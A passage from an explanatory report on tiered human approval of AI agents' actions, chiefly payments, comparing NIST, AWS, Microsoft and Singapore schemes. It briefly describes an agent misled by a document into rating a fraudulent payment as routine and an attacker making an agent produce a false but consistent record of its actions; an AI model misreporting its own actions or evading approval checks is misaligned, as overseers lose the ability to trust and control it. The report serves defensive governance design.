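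The company can use the system's rating to decide who may change the agent's instructions, how often to audit the agent and how much the agent may do in a day. The company can then use the action's rating to decide who must approve a particular payment.

### What one review is worth

Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, d the probability that a separate approver catches the error, and L the loss if nobody does. On average, a review saves p × d × L. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the approver catches half of the wrong ones, and the company loses the full amount of any that get through. A review then saves an average of $0.10 on the $200 paper purchase and $200 on the $400,000 equipment purchase. If each review costs $5 of Omar's time, the company loses a net $4.90 by reviewing the paper purchase and saves a net $195 by reviewing the equipment purchase. The paper purchase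 illustrates Ferraiolo and Kuhn's warning that a rigid rule can cost more than the loss it prevents.

A review pays for itself when L is above c/(p × d), where c is its cost. The result depends heavily on numbers that few companies know well:

| Assumption changed | Payment size at which a review pays for itself |
|---|---|
| None | $10,000 |
| The approver catches 13.6 percent of errors, like Anthropic's testers | About $36,800 |
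| One payment in 10,000 is wrong | $100,000 |
| The company recovers 80 percent of the money it pays out wrongly | $50,000 |
| A review costs $50 because payments wait half a day | $100,000 |

The second row shows that, oddly, the worse Omar is at catching errors, the fewer payments the formula sends him. Before raising the threshold, the company should try to help him catch more errors, for instance by showing him the invoice instead of the agent's summary.

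The same method can test the company's rule that payments above $250,000 need two approvers. If the second approver catches half of what the first one misses, the second review pays for itself on payments of $20,000 or more. On a payment of $250,000 it saves $62.50, so the higher threshold makes sense only if a second approval costs about that much. This is possible when approvers are scarce and suppliers charge for late payment.

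### Where expected loss misleads

Averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose one kind of action has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a loss of $40 million. A review that costs $5 and catches half of such errors saves only $2 on average. But one loss of $40 million counts the same in that average as 40,000 losses of $1,000. A company with $10 million in the bank would survive the smaller losses if they were spread over enough years, but it wouldn't survive the single large one.

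Nobody can establish such a small probability from experience, either. If the company has taken 100,000 of these actions without a disaster, it can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, the same review would save $600. The company's records are consistent with both figures, so the calculation cannot show whether the review is worthwhile.

Irreversible harm is difficult for a different reason, as L can't be based on the cost of a repair. When the company can restore deleted data from a backup, L is only that cost, provided somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes the only copy of a patient's records, they can't be restored, and much of the harm falls on the patient, whose losses never appear in the company's accounts. Managers can still choose a figure for L, but the result then depends on the figure they choose.

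The estimate of p, one wrong payment in 1,000, covers only accidents, so deliberate misuse makes it unreliable. Once Emma learns that payments below $10,000 need no approval, she can submit false ones for $9,900, so the rule itself raises the rate of wrong payments just under the threshold.

Random checks reduce this problem cheaply. If the system sends 5 percent of small payments to Omar, the average cost is 25 cents per payment. Suppose Emma submits 40 false payments of $9,900, totaling $396,000, and Omar catches half of the false payments he reviews. He has about a 64 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.975⁴⁰), though some of the money may be gone by then.

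### How much NIST leaves open

NIST's catalogue of security controls leaves most of these decisions to each organisation. Control AC-5, on separation of duties, has each organisation identify and document the duties it needs to separate, but does not list them. Organisations start from a standard set of controls (a baseline) and adjust it to their circumstances (tailoring).

An overlay is a ready-made set of adjustments for one kind of technology. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, people writing an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them for particular risks, add guidance, and fill in values the catalogue leaves blank. An overlay for agents could name "instructing an agent" and "approving its action" as duties to separate under AC-5.

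NIST has yet to publish a control overlay for AI agents. It began the project in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists single agents and groups of agents among five proposed use cases, but its only draft is an annotated outline for predictive AI, the kind that recommends products or assesses credit.

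Until an agent overlay exists, each agency has to decide which duties to separate when it uses agents. This suits a small office that cannot staff every separation, but it also lets an agency comply with AC-5 by documenting a list that omits the duties most open to fraud. An assessor can easily check whether the agency separated the listed duties, but will find it harder to show that the list is wrong.

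### Schemes from AWS, Microsoft and Singapore

AWS publishes two schemes for grading agents' actions. Under its security guidance, an agent may read data without approval, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, possibly from several people or through a separate channel. The rating depends on the type of action, the resource it affects, and signals such as the request's frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies.

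The other scheme, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk ones run while the system notifies an operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. An automatic filter first removes actions that break policy, so people see only the doubtful cases.

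The two schemes can lead to different requirements for the same action. A minor change to a customer's record might wait for a reviewer under the first and go ahead with only a notification under the second. Notification is enough only if the operator can undo the change before it does harm.

AWS argues that uniform oversight either slows routine work or lets serious decisions through, but it provides no measurements. Its risk tiers also don't specify whether people may review their own requests. AWS recommends one approval mechanism when the user is also the approver and another when the reviewer is someone else. If a company chose the first for high-risk payments, employees would approve their own requests.

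Microsoft's identity service, Entra, can base approval requirements on the risk of the requester rather than the action. Microsoft's *Configure ID Protection-based approvals for access package requests in Entitlement Management (Preview)* covers employees who request an access package, a bundle of permissions. If Microsoft's software rates the employee's account as risky, for instance because an intruder may be using it, Entra adds an approval stage before the usual ones. The request continues only if a security administrator approves it, and Entra denies it if nobody acts within 14 days.

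This feature controls access to resources, but a company could use the same idea for agents' actions. If Emma's account showed signs of a break-in, even a $200 payment from her agent would deserve extra review. A low risk rating does not remove the standard approvals, so an attacker who managed to get a false low rating would still have to get past them.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has dealt with systems and actions separately. Its draft guidelines for financial institutions, announced in *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), cover systems. Under the draft, institutions would assess each use of AI by impact, complexity and reliance, and apply controls in proportion.

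MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026), basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting require much closer scrutiny. The rules on governance and risk assessment start on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over the life of a system, including human oversight, start on 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

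The "reliance" part of the assessment covers both the autonomy an institution gives the AI and the degree of human oversight, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Including oversight could lead to circular reasoning. A bank might rate its payment agent as low risk because Omar approves everything, then use that rating to justify dropping his approval. To avoid this, it should first rate the agent as though nobody reviewed its actions, then decide how much review that risk requires.

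In July 2026, MAS and industry partners published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework that applies to single actions. It places a checkpoint between the agent and the systems it acts on. According to Fintech News Singapore, the checkpoint either runs a proposed action, rejects it, sends it to a person, or runs it and flags it for monitoring.

Boksic's *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (2026) lists the five factors behind that decision: reversibility, financial size, harm to customers, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty. A check for novelty would catch a $5,000 payment to a supplier the company has never used, which a limit on amounts would miss. Boksic, whose employer sells monitoring software, points out that the system can recognise something unusual only if it has a record of what is normal. Banks do not have to follow the framework, because it is neither regulatory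 guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

### An example with three tiers

Emma's company could combine these ideas in three tiers. The amounts are illustrative. If an action has features from more than one tier, it goes into the highest of them.

| | Low | Medium | High |
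|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Up to $10,000 to a known supplier | $10,000 to $250,000, or any first payment to a new supplier | Above $250,000 |
| Other actions | Drafting a document | A software change that the team can reverse within an hour | Deleting the only copy of data; changing the approval rules |
| Who may approve | The requester, if the company wants a confirmation | Someone eligible, with authority over the budget or system | Eligible people from different reporting lines, at least one of whom knows the subject |
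| Is the requester barred? | No | Yes, like everyone else who shaped the action | Yes, like everyone else who shaped the action |
| Freshness of the eligibility check | Records up to a day old | Records up to five minutes old when the action runs | Records read in the same step as the action, and a new login for each approval |
| Independent approvers | None, with random checks on 5 percent | One | Two |

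In the low tier, the system checks whether Emma may still spend the company's money, using records that can be a day old. If the company dismissed her at 9 a.m., she might still be able to make small payments until the next morning. A daily cap on each employee's total spending would limit the damage.

To apply the table, the enforcement point needs a policy that can return obligations along with a decision. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* writes this as Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ). Evaluating a request q against the policies Π gives a decision d and a set of obligations Γ, such as human approval or an audit record. For Emma's payment, d would be "allow" and Γ would include two independent approvals and a fresh reading of the directory. The enforcement point should hold the money until the system has met every obligation.

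### The case for fixed rules

An auditor can check a payment under a fixed two-person rule by comparing the names on it. If the rule varies by risk tier, the auditor must also work out whether the payment was in the right tier, which may depend on what the company knew about the supplier that day.

A fixed rule also helps approvers resist pressure. Suppose the finance director phones Omar and insists that Emma's payment go out tonight. If every payment needs two approvals, Omar can simply cite the rule. But if the number of approvals depends on risk, the director can argue that this is really a medium-risk payment because the supplier is reputable and the factory could return the equipment. All of that may be true, and Omar would have to win an argument with someone senior to him.

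Over the years, such arguments tend to lower the tiers. People notice when an approval delays a payment but not when it deters fraud, so requests to relax the rules arrive steadily, while requests to tighten them mostly follow a loss.

But a fixed rule can fail in ways the records don't show. If printer paper needs two approvals, busy employees may share a login or use the emergency override every week. The auditor then finds two names on each payment and concludes that the rule works. Lawmakers also find it hard to keep a rule completely fixed. Even the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches has an exception for cases where it would be disproportionate.

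### A fixed minimum with adjustable rules above it

The company could instead fix a minimum and let risk add to it, as Entra does when it puts an extra stage before the standard approvals. The minimum should contain the conditions that cost almost nothing to check and those without which an approval is worth little:

- Nobody who shaped an action may give an independent approval for it.
- The system checks every approver's eligibility again when the action runs.
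- No agent may give an approval that has to come from a person, or change the rules, the tiers or the records behind them.
- The system records who approved, what they approved, and which tier applied.

The number of approvers, their training and how recently they must have logged in can then vary with risk. This satisfies much of the argument for fixed rules. The finance director can still argue that one approver is enough, but not that it should be Emma. An auditor can test every independent approval in every tier against the same four conditions.

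The bottom tier is the weak point, because anyone who can get an action reclassified as low-risk avoids the need for independent approval. The company therefore also needs a fixed list of actions that can never be low-risk, such as the first payment to a new bank account, a deletion without a backup, or a change to the list of approvers.

Teams may also come to treat the minimum as all they need to do. The company can make the stricter rules the default and ask for a written reason to relax them, which at least gives auditors a record to review.

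Tiered rules with a fixed minimum still seem better than a single rule for everything or tiers with no minimum, because they keep the protections that take little effort everywhere and save people's time for the actions that need it. This conclusion rests on reasoning, since none of the schemes above comes with a comparison of losses under tiered and uniform rules.

### Who sets the tier

Emma should not set the tier for her own requests, and neither should a manager who benefits when her purchases go through quickly. MAS makes an institution's board and senior management responsible for setting its risk appetite, meaning how much risk it will accept. A board can decide that no one person may release more than $250,000, but it cannot classify every tool an agent uses. Finance or risk staff who don't depend on the purchases can turn the board's limits into tiers. They will need engineers to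 tell them such things as whether the company can reverse a particular deletion.

Changing the tiers is a high-risk action. Like the script at Bashi AI, someone at Emma's company could remove an approval without changing any payment. They could raise the limit for low-risk payments from $10,000 to $500,000, and the edit might look like routine maintenance. Two people should approve any such change, and neither should be someone whose own requests would become easier to get approved.

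### Large actions in small pieces

Adding up the payments for one order stops an agent from splitting that order, but Emma could also spread false payments over many orders. To catch this, the system can set the tier from a running total for each bank account, counting everything the company has paid to it in the past 30 days or is about to pay, across all agents and requesters. Emma's second payment of $9,900 would bring the total to $19,800, which would put that payment in the medium tier. As with single-use approvals, the system has to update the total in the same transaction that releases the payment.

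An honest supplier that sends weekly invoices would soon exceed $10,000 too. The company can have Omar approve a contract once that specifies the supplier, bank account and yearly maximum, then let payments within those terms go through. AWS calls this a persistent trust grant. It advises companies to make each grant revocable, to limit it to a specific command, resource or set of values, and never to issue one that covers every future action of a given type.

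Totals cannot detect a task split into different kinds of action. An agent might add a supplier on Monday, change its bank details on Tuesday and pay it on Wednesday, with each step acceptable by itself. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) notes that existing policy software typically decides each request independently and so misses combinations that nobody authorized. It proposes keeping a record of what the agent has already done. For example, an agent that has read confidential files could lose permission to send messages outside the company for the rest of the session.

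Tallam tested the core of this design but not a complete system with live agents. The design also depends on how far back the record goes. If the company clears the record after each session, an agent can read the files in one session and send the message in the next. For payments, the record should cover the supplier and the people behind the request for as long as a fraud might take, which could be months.

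### Agents that rate their own risk

Ordinary software with fixed rules should determine the tier of each action, and therefore whether it needs approval. The agent already has the context to decide this itself, but a document that misleads it into paying a false supplier could also lead it to classify the payment as routine. For this reason, AWS advises against relying on a language model to classify a request if the model has read the same untrusted content. If a developer also uses a model to classify actions, the software should check the model's classifications.

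The facts those rules use must come from outside the agent, as in an eligibility check. SAFR lets a bank choose between an agent that produces its own record of each proposed action and a gateway that intercepts the agent's actual calls. Boksic notes a warning in the framework's paper about the first option, which is that an attacker could make the agent produce a false but consistent account of what it did.

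Fixed rules work well for amounts but badly when the risk depends on what a message means. They can't distinguish a lunch invitation from a contractual promise, which may be why AWS puts all messages to outsiders in its stricter group. A model could help with these cases if the company lets the model's assessment raise an action's tier but never lower it. A misled model could then cause some unnecessary reviews, but it couldn't remove an approval that the rules require.

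### When to review a tier

An agent's risk tier can become wrong when the agent changes. McKinsey reports that agents in live use often need adjustments every couple of days, so a full review after each one would be impractical. The company can review the tier when the agent gets a new tool, wider permissions or a different AI model, or when it starts handling many more payments. It should also review the tier after an incident or a change in the law.

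The approvers' behaviour can be another trigger. In its summary of Singapore's framework for agentic AI, LatticeFlow AI suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they answer, since rare overrides may indicate rubber-stamping and fast answers may indicate automation bias. AWS also recommends looking for signs of fatigue and adjusting the thresholds.

Rare overrides, like a high approval rate, are weak evidence of carelessness. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and Omar catches half of those, he will refuse about one in 2,000. At 20 payments a day, that is one refusal every 100 working days, so the company can learn almost nothing from a month without one. It might conclude that the payments are safe and lower the tier, or that Omar has stopped reading the requests and give him fewer. It can find out which is true by planting false payments. If he catches most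 of them, he probably refuses few payments because few are wrong.

Even then, the company may want to keep the approval. Pan, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene, as long as the bank can explain which risk the checkpoint controls. An approval that deters fraud would also produce few refusals, and lowering the tier would remove the deterrent.

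The company should therefore make it easier to raise a tier than to lower one. Any approver who sees something wrong could raise a tier immediately, and the higher tier would apply until someone had investigated. Lowering a tier should require the same two approvals as any other change to the tiers, after a review of the planted-error results and recent losses.
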